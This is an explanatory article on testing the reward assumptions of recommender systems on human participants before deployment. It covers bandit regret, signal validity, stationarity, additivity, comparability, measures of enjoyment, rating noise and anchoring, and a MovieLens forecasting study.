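# Testing the Reward Assumptions of Recommender Systems on Human Participants Before Deployment

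## What a reward assumption is and how people can test it

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks a few items for a person from a collection too large to browse. It might choose the next video or song, or the order of posts in a feed. Most large recommenders learn from what people do. After each recommendation, the system receives a number called the reward signal, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none, or the seconds of a video that the person watched. It then adjusts its later picks to increase that number. Companies use clicks and seconds because their servers already record them for every user at almost no cost, while enjoyment isn't recorded this way.

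A reward assumption is a claim about how the reward signal relates to what users enjoy, and the algorithm's success depends on that claim. One example is "People finish the videos they like." Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* that researchers seldom test such claims on human subjects, partly because they lack public tools. A test does not require a platform with millions of users. A researcher can recruit some people, show them items in an order chosen by the algorithm or the researcher, ask how much they enjoyed each one, and check whether the answers fit the claim.

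Commercial recommender systems often combine several signals into one reward. Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the core formula. Machine-learned models predict how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a tweet. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get the tweet's engagement score, and tweets with higher scores rank higher. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company, now called X, released much more code in August 2026, including the parameters that weigh the different signals. Outsiders can study these weights but cannot learn from them whether readers were gladder to have seen the higher-scoring posts.

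### How a bandit algorithm learns

The simplest formal model of a recommender that learns from reward is the multi-armed bandit. The name refers to a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. In the basic version, as defined in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an algorithm has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, without seeing what the other arms would have given. Each arm's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the algorithm doesn't know. The algorithm therefore has to divide its rounds between exploring (trying arms to find out about them) and exploiting (picking the arm that has done best so far). Recommendation is a common application, and the first example in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*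 (2026) is choosing an item for a new user of an online cinema.

Suppose an app chooses among three kinds of short video: cooking, travel and comedy. Each kind is an arm, and the reward is the share of the video that the user watches. The app uses the explore-first algorithm, which tries every arm a set number of times, here twice, and then plays the arm with the highest average reward in all remaining rounds.

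| Round | Kind of video | Reward (share watched) | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooking | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Travel | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Comedy | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | Cooking | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | Travel | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 6 | Comedy | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 7 | Travel | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 8 | Travel | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 9 | Travel | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 | Travel | 0.6 | 5.6 |

After six rounds, the averages are 0.5 for cooking, 0.7 for travel and 0.4 for comedy, so the algorithm settles on travel. It is designed to maximize cumulative reward, the running total in the last column.

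Now suppose that this user's true averages, which nobody at the company can see, are 0.7 for cooking, 0.6 for travel and 0.4 for comedy. Two unlucky cooking videos hid the best arm. Regret is the measure of what such mistakes cost:

R(T) = T × μ(best) − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

Here μ(a) is the true mean reward of arm a, and aₜ is the arm that the algorithm picked in round t. Ten cooking videos would have earned 7.0 on average. The ten picks in the table were worth 2 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 5.8, so the regret is 1.2. (The word has a second technical sense. For Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, regret is what the user lost by following a recommendation when a better option existed.)

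Bandit theory consists largely of regret guarantees. With a suitable amount of exploration, explore-first keeps expected regret to the order of T^(2/3), and better algorithms reach the order of √T, which Leqi and colleagues give as the best possible rate. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof for explore-first uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, after N tries of an arm, the observed average lies within √(2 log T / N) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. This step requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, and it applies only to the mean of the reward signal.

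Suppose the same user's average enjoyment, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5 for cooking videos, 0.4 for travel and 0.8 for comedy. She loves comedy but stops watching each video as soon as she gets the joke. An algorithm that shows her cooking in every round has zero regret in share watched, so it is optimal under the theory. But its regret in enjoyment is 0.3 per round, or 300 over a thousand rounds. More data won't reduce this loss, because it will only strengthen the evidence that cooking has the highest share watched.

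### Four assumptions that link reward to enjoyment

Write r for the reward signal and e for enjoyment. Signal validity is the assumption that a higher reward signal means the user enjoyed or valued the item more:

r(i) > r(j) implies e(i) > e(j), on average

This assumption rests on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) dispute this idea in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with the example of a party guest who has eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. The host, deciding whether to refill it, cannot tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or would be relieved to see the bowl go to another table.

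Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one, "system 1", moves the user straight on to the next item whenever the current item appeals to it, which happens with probability p. Otherwise the reflective one, "system 2", decides whether to stay, and only its utility counts as the user's real interest. Suppose, for illustration, that each item is worth 1.5 to system 2 for as long as it wants more, that each item takes time worth 1, and that after each item there is a one-in-five chance that system 2 has had enough. System 2 then wants five items on average and gains 2.5 from them. Each item after that loses the user 1, and the expected number of such items is p/(1 − p). At p = 1/2, the user sees one extra item on average, so sessions average six items and the user's net gain is 1.5. If the platform moves to content that appeals to system 1 more often, raising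 p to 2/3, sessions lengthen to seven items, an improvement by the usual measure, but the user's gain falls to 0.5. At p = 3/4 the gain would be negative, and a user who foresaw this would stop opening the app.

This is theory, and how often real feeds work this way remains an open question. To test signal validity, a researcher can randomly assign people to one of two feeds, or one of two sets of items, that differ in reward signal. It would contradict signal validity if the group with the higher reward signal enjoyed its feed or items no more than the other group did.

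Engineers know that clicks are weak evidence of satisfaction. *SaFRO* (2026), on short-video search, says that clicks reflect only superficial engagement, and that retention, meaning whether people come back, is closer to satisfaction but coarse, noisy and slow to arrive. *GenRec* (2026), on a ranking model at Netflix, describes a compromise in which separate models, trained on historical data, give more weight to the kinds of engagement that tend to precede return visits or wider exploration of the catalogue. In the two-systems model this is an improvement, because system 2 makes the decision to open the app. But it is still an assumption of signal validity, now about predicted returns instead of clicks.

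Stationarity is the assumption that a user's average reward from one kind of item does not change over time or with what came before:

μ(k, at round t, after any history) = μ(k)

The assumption fails when a person's enjoyment of something changes with repetition. Someone might enjoy a recommended restaurant on the first visit but tire of it by the fifth, a decline psychologists call satiation. Enjoyment can also grow, as when a listener comes to like an unfamiliar kind of music. Explore-first is very vulnerable to both changes because it stops trying alternatives. In the table, it commits to travel after two travel videos, and it would keep showing travel however bored the user became.

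Current work still uses the assumption that rewards are stationary. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) adopts it for recommenders whose arms are content categories such as sports and politics, on the ground that average engagement with a category is stable over weeks. Even if that is true, it may not help much, because recommendations go to individuals, and the average over all users stays flat if half of them are tiring of sport while the other half warm to it. A difference in mean enjoyment when people get the same items in a different order would contradict stationarity, and Leqi and colleagues found one within half an hour in an experiment with comics. When the assumption fails, an engineer can often use a different version of the problem. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* lists versions in which rewards drift at random or change only a limited number of times, but somebody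 must first find out how the rewards change.

Additivity is the assumption that the value of a session is the sum of the rewards of its items:

V(session) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Additivity is the assumption that the scores for individual items add up to the value of the whole session. It fails when each score is right at the time but the total is wrong, as when a person laughs at each of forty clips and closes the app annoyed at the lost hour. Additivity and stationarity can fail separately. If the fifth restaurant visit earns a lower score than the first, stationarity has failed, but the five scores may still add up to a fair account of the whole. Researchers can test additivity by looking for two sessions of equal length where the one with the larger sum gets the lower rating afterwards, which is called hindsight satisfaction. The comics experiment gives a hint of this pattern. One algorithm's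 readers gave an average total of 323.70 and another's gave 307.59, yet 75.00% of the former and 80.49% of the latter said that the recommendations had captured their preferences. With about 40 readers per algorithm, that gap is 30 people against 33. Some engineers have moved away from item-by-item sums for their own reasons. The reward model in *SaFRO* scores a whole list of results at once, and its satisfaction reward drops to zero if the user has to reword the query.

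Comparability is the assumption that the same reward value means the same amount of enjoyment for different users (u and w) and different items (i and j):

r(u, i) = r(w, j) implies e(u, i) = e(w, j), on average

Raw watch time counts two minutes of a two-minute clip the same as two minutes of a feature film. *FlexRec* (2026) follows earlier work in dividing watch time by the length of the video, but this creates a different problem, because watching all of a ten-second clip scores 1.0 while watching twenty minutes of a forty-minute documentary scores 0.5. For ratings from 1 to 5, the same paper uses 2^rating − 1, so a five counts for 31 and a four for 15. One five therefore outweighs two fours, regardless of how generous the rater is.

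Differences between people are harder to see than differences in length. Uğurel and Yabe note that two users who tend to visit the same places may weigh the journey against the enjoyment differently, and conclude that "behavioral similarity is not welfare similarity". *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that at Pinterest, a dwell-time threshold that varied with the user's state performed better than one threshold for everybody, which suggests that the same dwell time can mean different things for different users.

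The comparability a bandit needs depends on whose rewards it pools. A bandit that learns about each person only from that person's rewards needs them to be comparable across items only. By contrast, the running example in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) is a platform that recommends cleaning companies based on previous customers' ratings, which it takes to represent each company's quality. A company that happens to get several stern customers early on will look worse than it is. To test comparability, a researcher could collect cases with the same reward value and ask about enjoyment with a separate measure. The assumption would be contradicted if the answers differed systematically, for instance between heavy and light users or between long and short items.

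### Four ways of checking an assumption

The evidence can come from a platform's logs, simulated users, an experiment on recruited participants, or a live test on the platform.

| Way of checking | Who responds | What it records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged data | Past users, to the old algorithm's picks | Behaviour | Items that the old algorithm did not show; enjoyment |
| Simulated users | A model of users | Whatever the modeller defines | Independence from the modeller's own assumptions |
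| Human-subject experiment | Recruited participants | Enjoyment and behaviour, item by item | Long periods, large numbers, natural use |
| Live test | Users of the product | Behaviour over weeks or months | Enjoyment, unless the platform also asks |

Logs are large and easy to collect, but they can't settle whether a reward assumption is true. They record behaviour only for items that somebody saw. In the ten-round example, the log contains two cooking videos with an average of 0.5, and explore-first will never add a third, however long it runs. Leqi and colleagues call this exposure bias. They also mention censoring, which occurs because people with strong opinions write most of the reviews. Public data sets of ratings, they add, lack trajectories, which are the sequences of recommendations each user received and the user's response to each. Without trajectories, nobody can study the effect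 of one recommendation on the next. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) explains that a new algorithm changes what people see and therefore how they behave, so a model of the old data has to predict outside the range of that data.

Statisticians can correct some of this by reweighting the log, provided that the old algorithm picked items partly at random. This gives them an estimate of the click rate under the new algorithm, but they can't tell whether a click means enjoyment from a log that has no record of enjoyment.

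Simulation avoids the problem of missing items. Hsu and colleagues built simulated newcomers to YouTube Music, who select or skip artists and decide when to stop. They trained them on data from several earlier algorithms so that the models would cope better with a new one. They report that the simulation reliably predicted how new algorithms performed on key metrics in live use, which is good evidence about behaviour. However, they used the artists each person listened to longest in the first weeks on the service as a proxy for true taste, so the simulation assumes signal validity. Uğurel and Yabe go further and define the utility of their synthetic travellers as the benefit of an outing minus the cost of getting there, plus a random term. They can then calculate what each traveller would have gained from every alternative, which nobody can observe in real life. Their results show what would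 follow if real people had this kind of utility.

It is useful to check how a simulation measures satisfaction. *RecoMind* (2025), whose subtitle refers to optimising in-session user satisfaction, reports that simulated users watched 2.9% more videos, watched 9.1% more for at least ten seconds, saved 4.8% more and hid 2.5% fewer. All four figures are based on counts of behaviour. Language models used as raters call for the same caution.

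A live test, usually an A/B test, randomly assigns real users to the old or the new version and compares the outcomes. Hsu and colleagues call it the "gold standard" but list several drawbacks. A poor algorithm annoys the people who get it, some of them may leave for good, and a statistically reliable result can take a long time. If two bandits learn from shared data, as in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, each also benefits from the other's exploration, so the comparison no longer shows how either would perform alone. A more serious problem is that an A/B test usually compares behaviour. In the two-systems example, the result would have favoured the version with seven items per session over the one with six, even though the version with seven left users worse off.

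Live tests outside the big platforms lose participants along the way. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) describes a randomised deployment of a quiz recommender with 713 registered users. Of these, 385 interacted with at least one quiz item and 211 answered the 30 items that the analysis required. The comparison between early and late performance included only 52 people, 23 with the new algorithm and 29 without. It favoured the new algorithm by 0.0623, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.119. Since participants were filtered after random assignment, the algorithm may have influenced who remained in the comparison. According to the paper, the result is also sensitive to how one defines a responder.

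A big advantage of running a small study before launch is that the researcher can ask people what they enjoyed. The researcher also controls the order of the items, including orders a real product would avoid, such as ten of one kind in a row, and keeps the complete sequence for every participant. No customers are exposed to a bad algorithm during the test. Such a study is also inexpensive. Leqi and colleagues analysed data from 316 people, each paid $7.50 for less than half an hour's work, or about $2,400 in total before fees.

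Such a study is less realistic than ordinary use. Half an hour is too short to show whether people tire of something over months, and a handful of item types poorly represents a catalogue of millions of items. Paying everyone to get through fifty items also removes the choices that system 2 makes in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, which are whether to open the app and, when system 1 allows it, when to leave. Asking for a score after each item probably makes people more reflective than they are when using the app at home late at night. A study of this kind can show that an assumption fails for these people and these items. If it finds no failure, the assumption may still fail under longer or freer use.

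In a different kind of bandit experiment, the human subjects play the bandit themselves. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) draws on two such data sets from psychology. In one, participants choose between two coloured buttons that represent slot machines and win or lose points. In the other, 31 men choose among four coloured squares whose payoffs drift at random, under instructions to collect as many points as possible. Because the experimenters set the reward distributions, these studies can show how people explore but not whether a reward stands for enjoyment. To test a reward assumption, the algorithm or a fixed schedule has to pick the item, and the person has to supply the reward. In one group studied by Leqi and colleagues, participants did both jobs. They chose the kind of comic they would read next and then scored it for enjoyment.

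## Measuring whether people enjoyed a recommendation

The comic readers scored each comic as soon as they had read it. The researchers could instead have asked them which of two comics they liked better, or asked only at the end about the whole half-hour. People's answers to these questions can conflict, so a reward signal may look valid against one measure of enjoyment and invalid against another. Researchers should therefore choose a measure that suits the assumption they want to test, and do so before they see any results.

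### Experienced, remembered and predicted enjoyment

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, distinguish several meanings of "utility". Experienced enjoyment (their "instant utility") is how good a moment feels at the time. Remembered enjoyment is a person's later judgement of a whole episode, and predicted enjoyment is what they expect to feel. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, and it is the only one of these that a log of clicks reveals. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning and has no preference between the toasters, so a record of his choices would not show that one of them hurts him.

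People with normal memories also make systematic errors. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched sixteen short, plotless film clips, half pleasant (a coral reef) and half unpleasant (an amputation), and moved a sliding knob to show how they felt. Each clip had a version lasting about 45 seconds and another lasting about two minutes. People's later ratings followed the average of how they felt at the most intense moment and at the end, with a mean correlation of 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. After the researchers controlled for that average, the clip's length had almost no correlation with the rating (0.06 and −0.02). Psychologists call the first pattern the peak-end rule and the second duration neglect.

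Under the peak-end rule, the order of videos in a session affects the session's score. If a viewer scores four videos 3, 6, 7 and 8, in that order, her peak and last scores are both 8, so the peak-end average is 8. If she had seen the videos in reverse and given each the same score as before, the average would have been (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5, although the scores in both sessions add up to 24.

Duration neglect can even lead people to choose more pain. In the main experiment in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993), 32 people held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one. This looks like a mistake by their own standards, because in unpublished experiments mentioned in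 the paper, people who compared descriptions of the two trials almost always preferred the shorter one.

These were brief episodes that people sat through passively, and few of them resemble an evening on a video app. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.581 between peak-end scores and later judgements (95% interval 0.487 to 0.661), and essentially no effect of duration. The plain average of all the moments did about as well as the peak-end score. So a judgement made afterwards may be a fair guide to average enjoyment, but using it to compare sessions of different lengths is riskier.

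People also make errors when they predict how much they will like something. Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, asked people how their liking for something would change over a week of daily exposure, and then exposed them to it. The main study used plain yogurt and short pieces of music. Most often people predicted that they would like the thing less, even when they came to like it more or dislike it less. Their predicted changes had little or no correlation with the actual ones. *Self-prediction of hedonic trajectories for repeated use of body products and foods* (2006) describes a similar test in which 20 students and 20 of their parents tried four unfamiliar products for eight days. The parents predicted no better than their children, so age doesn't seem to help. A researcher who wants to test stationarity therefore has to have participants go through the repetitions,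 because asking them whether they would get tired of something is not a valid test.

People can also mispredict how much they will enjoy a single experience. In 2009 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues studied women's forecasts of how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Time reports that 33 women took part. Some based their predictions on the man's profile and photograph, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Forecasts based on the other woman's report had 49% less error. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, both groups had the same information by the time the date began, so the difference came from the forecasts, not the dates.

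Recommenders that predict one person's rating from the ratings of similar people use the same method on a large scale. Gilbert argues in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) that it works because people react to most experiences in very similar ways. The article adds that another person's reaction is a poor guide where reactions vary widely, and taste in films or music may well be such a case.

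### Six measures and what each can test

| Measure | What it captures | Assumption it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after each item | Experienced enjoyment, seconds later | Signal validity, stationarity, comparability | Noise; personal use of the scale |
| "Do you want to see more like this?" | Predicted enjoyment and present appetite | Signal validity, where reward should stand for wanted content | Poor forecasts of one's own taste |
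| Choice between two items | Relative enjoyment | Signal validity within one person | No information on how much either item pleased |
| Forecast before viewing | Predicted enjoyment | None by itself | Nothing has happened yet |
| Hindsight satisfaction | Remembered enjoyment of a session | Additivity | Duration neglect |
| Willingness to return | Remembered enjoyment and decision utility | Signal validity for whole sessions | Habit, payment, alternatives |

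A rating right after each item is the most useful of the six for most purposes. Only a series of these ratings can show whether people enjoy the tenth cooking video as much as the first. Constant questions could spoil the experience. Kahneman and colleagues cite several studies in which reporting feelings in real time had little or no effect on people's overall judgement afterwards, but people who browse a feed at their own pace may mind the interruption more than people who sit through a film clip.

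Ratings are weaker for comparing enjoyment between people, because two people can enjoy an item equally and give it different scores. Some evidence suggests that people share a scale, at least for discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues report that an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 colonoscopy patients every minute, and that the peak-end average of these estimates correlated 0.71 with the patients' own later judgements. Agreement is unlikely to be that strong for a mildly funny comic. A cautious researcher compares each person's ratings with that person's own average, which removes differences in how generously people rate but also any real differences in how much they enjoyed themselves overall.

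"Do you want to see more like this?" is closer to the decision a recommender has to make than a question about enjoyment. Someone who has just enjoyed a fifth cat video may still answer no. Studies of social media feeds have used questions of this kind. But the answer is partly a forecast, and people tend to overestimate how much variety they will want. *Is variety the spice of life* gives the example of a shopper who buys a week's yogurt in several flavours and ends the week with the less-liked ones left over. "Like this" is also vague, because it could refer to the topic, the presenter or the length.

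Asking people to choose between two items avoids the rating scale. Even a person who never gives five stars can say which of two songs was better, and the researcher can check how often the song with the higher reward wins. Choices don't show whether the person liked either song, so a researcher can't add them up to get the value of a session. They can also be unreliable. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers sampled their choice again and explained it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. This suggests that many of the choices reflected weak preferences, though it doesn't prove they were random, and that a researcher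 should give little weight to people's explanations of them. Researchers can show some pairs twice, with the positions swapped, to measure how often a person makes the same choice.

Hindsight satisfaction is the natural measure for additivity. Here the researcher needs to know when it makes sense to add up moments at all, and Kahneman and colleagues work out the conditions. Adding a neutral stretch must leave the value of the whole unchanged. Improving any moment must never make the whole worse. And replacing one part with a better part must improve the whole, whatever comes before or after. If these conditions hold, then the total value of an experience that lasts from time 0 to time D is

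V = ∫₀ᴰ v(u(t)) dt, with v(0) = 0

where u(t) is enjoyment at time t and v is a function that never decreases. To add up the raw scores, without the function v, the researcher must also assume that equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of enjoyment.

The condition about neutral stretches affects how researchers should add up scores. On a scale from 1 to 9, every extra item raises the sum, even one that the person hated. Ten items with a score of 5 add up to 50, while five items with a score of 8 add up to only 40. If 5 means "neither good nor bad" and the researcher subtracts it from each score, the totals become 0 and 15. The integral also runs over time, so a long item should count for more than a short one with the same score. Sessions with equal numbers of similar items avoid both problems.

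Kahneman and colleagues argue that the condition about replacing parts can hold even though earlier activities affect later preferences. For example, whether someone would rather spend the afternoon reading or walking depends on whether she spent the morning at a desk or on a tennis court. They reply that the scores already include this effect, because she enjoys the walk less if she is tired. The scores can therefore still be added, as with the restaurant visits.

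When the summed scores and the hindsight judgement disagree, as they seemed to in the comics data, either could be wrong. The sum may leave out something that matters to the person, such as regret over a lost hour, or she may give too little weight in hindsight to how long the pleasure lasted. Asking separately how long the episode was and how good it was on average, as Kahneman and colleagues suggest, would help distinguish these explanations.

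Kahneman and colleagues found that people generally choose to repeat the episode they remember as better, so errors in memory also affect whether people say they would return. Willingness to return is still the right measure for a company that rewards its algorithm for predicted return visits. In a paid study, though, participants' answers to "Would you come back?" partly depend on the pay. Offering an optional unpaid session and counting how many participants accept would give a better measure.

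### Random error in ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, write a person's rating of a film as a sum of four parts:

rating = common appeal of the film + generosity of the rater + personal match + noise

Sources of this noise include the person's mood, who they were with, and the difficulty of expressing an experience as a number of stars. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) found that the same user rates the same item differently on different occasions. Chen and colleagues measured this inconsistency on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender run by a research laboratory at the University of Minnesota. They found 1,444 cases, from 615 members, of the same person rating the same film twice, at least a month and typically three years apart. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.86 but were identical in only 49% of cases.

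Noise matters because it makes a good reward signal look worse than it is. Suppose that the observed signal is the true signal plus random error, and that the observed rating is true enjoyment plus random error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they add nothing to the covariance between signal and rating, but they do add to the variance of each. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from true differences. Dividing the unchanged covariance by the inflated standard deviations gives the attenuation formula:

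observed r = true r × √(reliability of signal × reliability of rating)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the researcher will observe

0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.8 × 0.735 ≈ 0.59

A team that had decided to accept only signals with a correlation of at least 0.7 would reject this one, even though most of the shortfall comes from unreliable ratings. To avoid this, the team can measure the ratings' reliability in the same study by asking participants to rate some items twice, then report the correlation before and after correcting for it. Agreement between repeated ratings is an imperfect estimate of reliability, because it is too high when people remember their first answer and too low when their taste has changed.

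Averaging also helps. If two ratings have independent errors and a reliability of 0.6 each, their mean has a reliability of 0.75, and the observed correlation in the example rises to 0.66. In *Rate it again*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) proposed cleaning up a recommender's data by having users re-rate items. Noise limits how well an algorithm can predict ratings, however much data it has. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, based on a user study at a commercial film site, defines this limit as the expected squared error of the best possible algorithm.

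Random noise is less harmful when the aim is to compare the average enjoyment of two groups. It makes the estimated difference between the averages less precise but doesn't tend to shrink it, so adding participants can make up for the noise.

### When a displayed prediction changes the rating

Adding participants doesn't correct an error that pushes everyone's ratings in the same direction. Many services show people a prediction, such as a number of stars or a "match" percentage, before they watch anything. Chen and colleagues cite two studies, by Cosley and colleagues in 2003 and by Adomavicius and colleagues in 2013, in which people's ratings moved towards the prediction they were shown, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

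*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a recommender's prediction changes people's ratings. Its 30 participants had already indicated which songs they liked and disliked. Before each ten-second excerpt, a supposed recommender predicted whether they would like or dislike it, and afterwards they rated it from 1 to 9. A "dislike" prediction lowered the ratings of liked songs by 0.781 points, and a "like" prediction raised the ratings of disliked songs by 0.547. These shifts are up to a tenth of the scale, even though participants already had opinions about the songs.

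Each participant used three versions of the recommender, whose predictions were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. After adjusting for differences between songs, Cheung and colleagues found that a "dislike" prediction lowered ratings by 0.255 points more when it came from the most accurate version than when it came from the least accurate one. This suggests that a recommender influences people's ratings more when they have reason to trust it. The experiment can't show whether the predictions changed how much people enjoyed the music or only the ratings they gave.

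Anchoring is a particular problem for tests of signal validity. If a "98% match" label makes people both more likely to press play and more generous in their ratings, clicks and ratings will rise together whether or not the film was good. The errors in the two measures are then correlated, so the attenuation formula no longer applies and the observed correlation can be higher than the true one. Hiding predictions during the test is safest. If the label is part of the product, the researcher can show it for a random half of the items and measure its effect.

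### How well people predict their own ratings: the MovieLens study

A person's forecast of how much they will like a film can be a useful reward signal or a standard to judge one against, but it can't test a reward assumption by itself. Chen and colleagues tested how good such forecasts are. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens showed a prompt on its homepage that named a film and asked members whether they had seen it. Those who hadn't could say how many stars they expected to give it. The site showed the prompt about 3.0 million times, and members left 98.8% unanswered. The answers contained 26,020 separate forecasts from 3,200 members.

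Only 551 of these forecasts, from 277 members, led to a usable rating, typically about two months later. Chen and colleagues required at least a day between the forecast and the rating. In another 284 cases the member rated the film sooner, usually within thirty minutes of saying they hadn't seen it. That is too soon to have watched the film, so the rating looks like a correction of their earlier answer.

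They compared the forecasts with the site's own predictions and with models they trained on up to 33.0 million ratings. Matrix factorisation gives each member and each film a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. The item-neighbourhood model predicts a rating from the member's ratings of similar films. The stacked model combines all the machine predictions with facts about the film and the member.

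| Prediction | Correlation with later rating, all 551 pairs | Correlation within each member | Pairs of a member's films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own forecast | 0.69 | 0.50 | 72% |
| Stacked model | 0.59 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.47 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.35 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.09 | 56% |
| Film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.20 | 62% |

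Across all pairs, people predicted their own ratings better than any of the machines. Adding their forecasts to the stacked model's inputs cut its mean squared error by 26%, so people evidently knew something about the film and themselves that the rating data lacked. Two differences may reconcile this with the speed-dating result. A film's average rating, the nearest thing here to a stranger's report, correlated only 0.25 with an individual's rating, which suggests that people differ more about films than Gilbert's explanation assumes. Film fans have also seen trailers and heard from friends, while the women in the speed-dating study had only one profile and a photograph.

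The other two columns are more relevant to a recommender, which has to choose among films for one person. In those columns, the forecasts' lead over the better models mostly disappears. Ordering could be scored only for the 77 members who later gave at least two films different ratings. For them, the forecasts and the trained models differed by 5 to 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Only MovieLens's own predictions were clearly worse than the forecasts. Part of the lead across all pairs may therefore come from people knowing how generously they rate, which doesn't help them choose between films.

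MovieLens's own correlation of 0.34 is low partly because its predictions varied so little. Of the 551 pairs, 445 involved films from the hundred that the site ranked highest for that member. Its predictions for those films were nearly all alike, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. Among the 60 pairs from a broader sample of films, the site's correlation was 0.54, although the members' forecasts still reached 0.84. Rating noise explains much less, since correcting for it, with the repeat-rating figure of 0.86 as the reliability, raises 0.34 only to about 0.37.

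Members might also have remembered their forecasts and repeated them as ratings. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 films that members had rated, typically about four years earlier, and then reported as unseen. The forecasts correlated 0.67 with those old ratings, which the forecasts could not have influenced. For these popular films with many ratings, the machines did at least as well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.73.

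Selective rating is harder to correct for. Members mostly watch films they expect to like, and they later rated 10.2% of the films they had forecast at five stars but only 0.6% of those they had forecast at one. The 551 pairs therefore overrepresent the high forecasts among all 26,020. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated how likely each forecast was to be followed by a rating and gave more weight to the rated films for which this was unlikely. After this correction, for films with at least 195 earlier ratings, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.75 with later ratings, compared with 0.53 for matrix factorisation and 0.44 for MovieLens.

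The correction leaves the study with the precision of about 170 pairs. It also works only if, among forecasts that are alike on everything recorded, whether a member rates the film is unrelated to how much she liked it. That is doubtful if people are less likely to rate films they stopped watching halfway. Chen and colleagues point out that an experiment in which people make forecasts and then watch assigned films would not need this assumption. Researchers who recruit participants and decide what they see can run that experiment.

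## Recruiting participants and building the study

A researcher who chooses what participants see can show everyone the same items or take items from each participant's own feed. A shared set, such as the comics Leqi and colleagues used, gives the researcher more control. Different groups can see the same items in different orders, and the researcher can check beforehand that none are upsetting. Items from a participant's own feed are closer to what the product shows. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Pandey and Milli describe recruiting 806 Twitter users and collecting tweets from their feeds with a Chrome extension. But hardly any two participants then see the same items, and a desktop extension misses what people see in the phone app.

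Tests of stationarity and additivity nearly always need a stock set, because researchers have to control the order of items. Captured feeds are better for testing signal validity in an existing product, because the assumption has to hold for the items that product picks for its users.

### Choosing a stock of items

Leqi and colleagues chose comics partly because people read them quickly. Watching 50 two-minute film clips would have taken each participant 100 minutes. At $15 an hour, that would have cost $25 per participant instead of $7.50.

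They also wanted a subject on which most people had no strong tastes. Many people already know what music they like, so a few recommendations may hardly affect how much they enjoy it. Weak tastes make a change in enjoyment easier to detect, but a change found with comics may not occur with music. Comics were not new to everyone, since 33 of the 78 people who read them in one of two fixed orders read comics daily. Two of the five series were political cartoons, one conservative and one liberal, and many people have firm views about those.

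Each series counted as one arm, so its comics needed to be fairly alike. The researchers took the 60 comics from 2018 with the most likes in each series, shuffled them once, and kept that order for everybody. The eighth family comic was therefore the same strip for every participant who got that far. This helps when comparing groups that read the same strips in different orders. Within one group, though, a low score for the eighth strip could mean that people were getting bored or that the strip wasn't funny. Shuffling each series afresh for every participant would separate these explanations, but it would add some noise to the comparison between groups.

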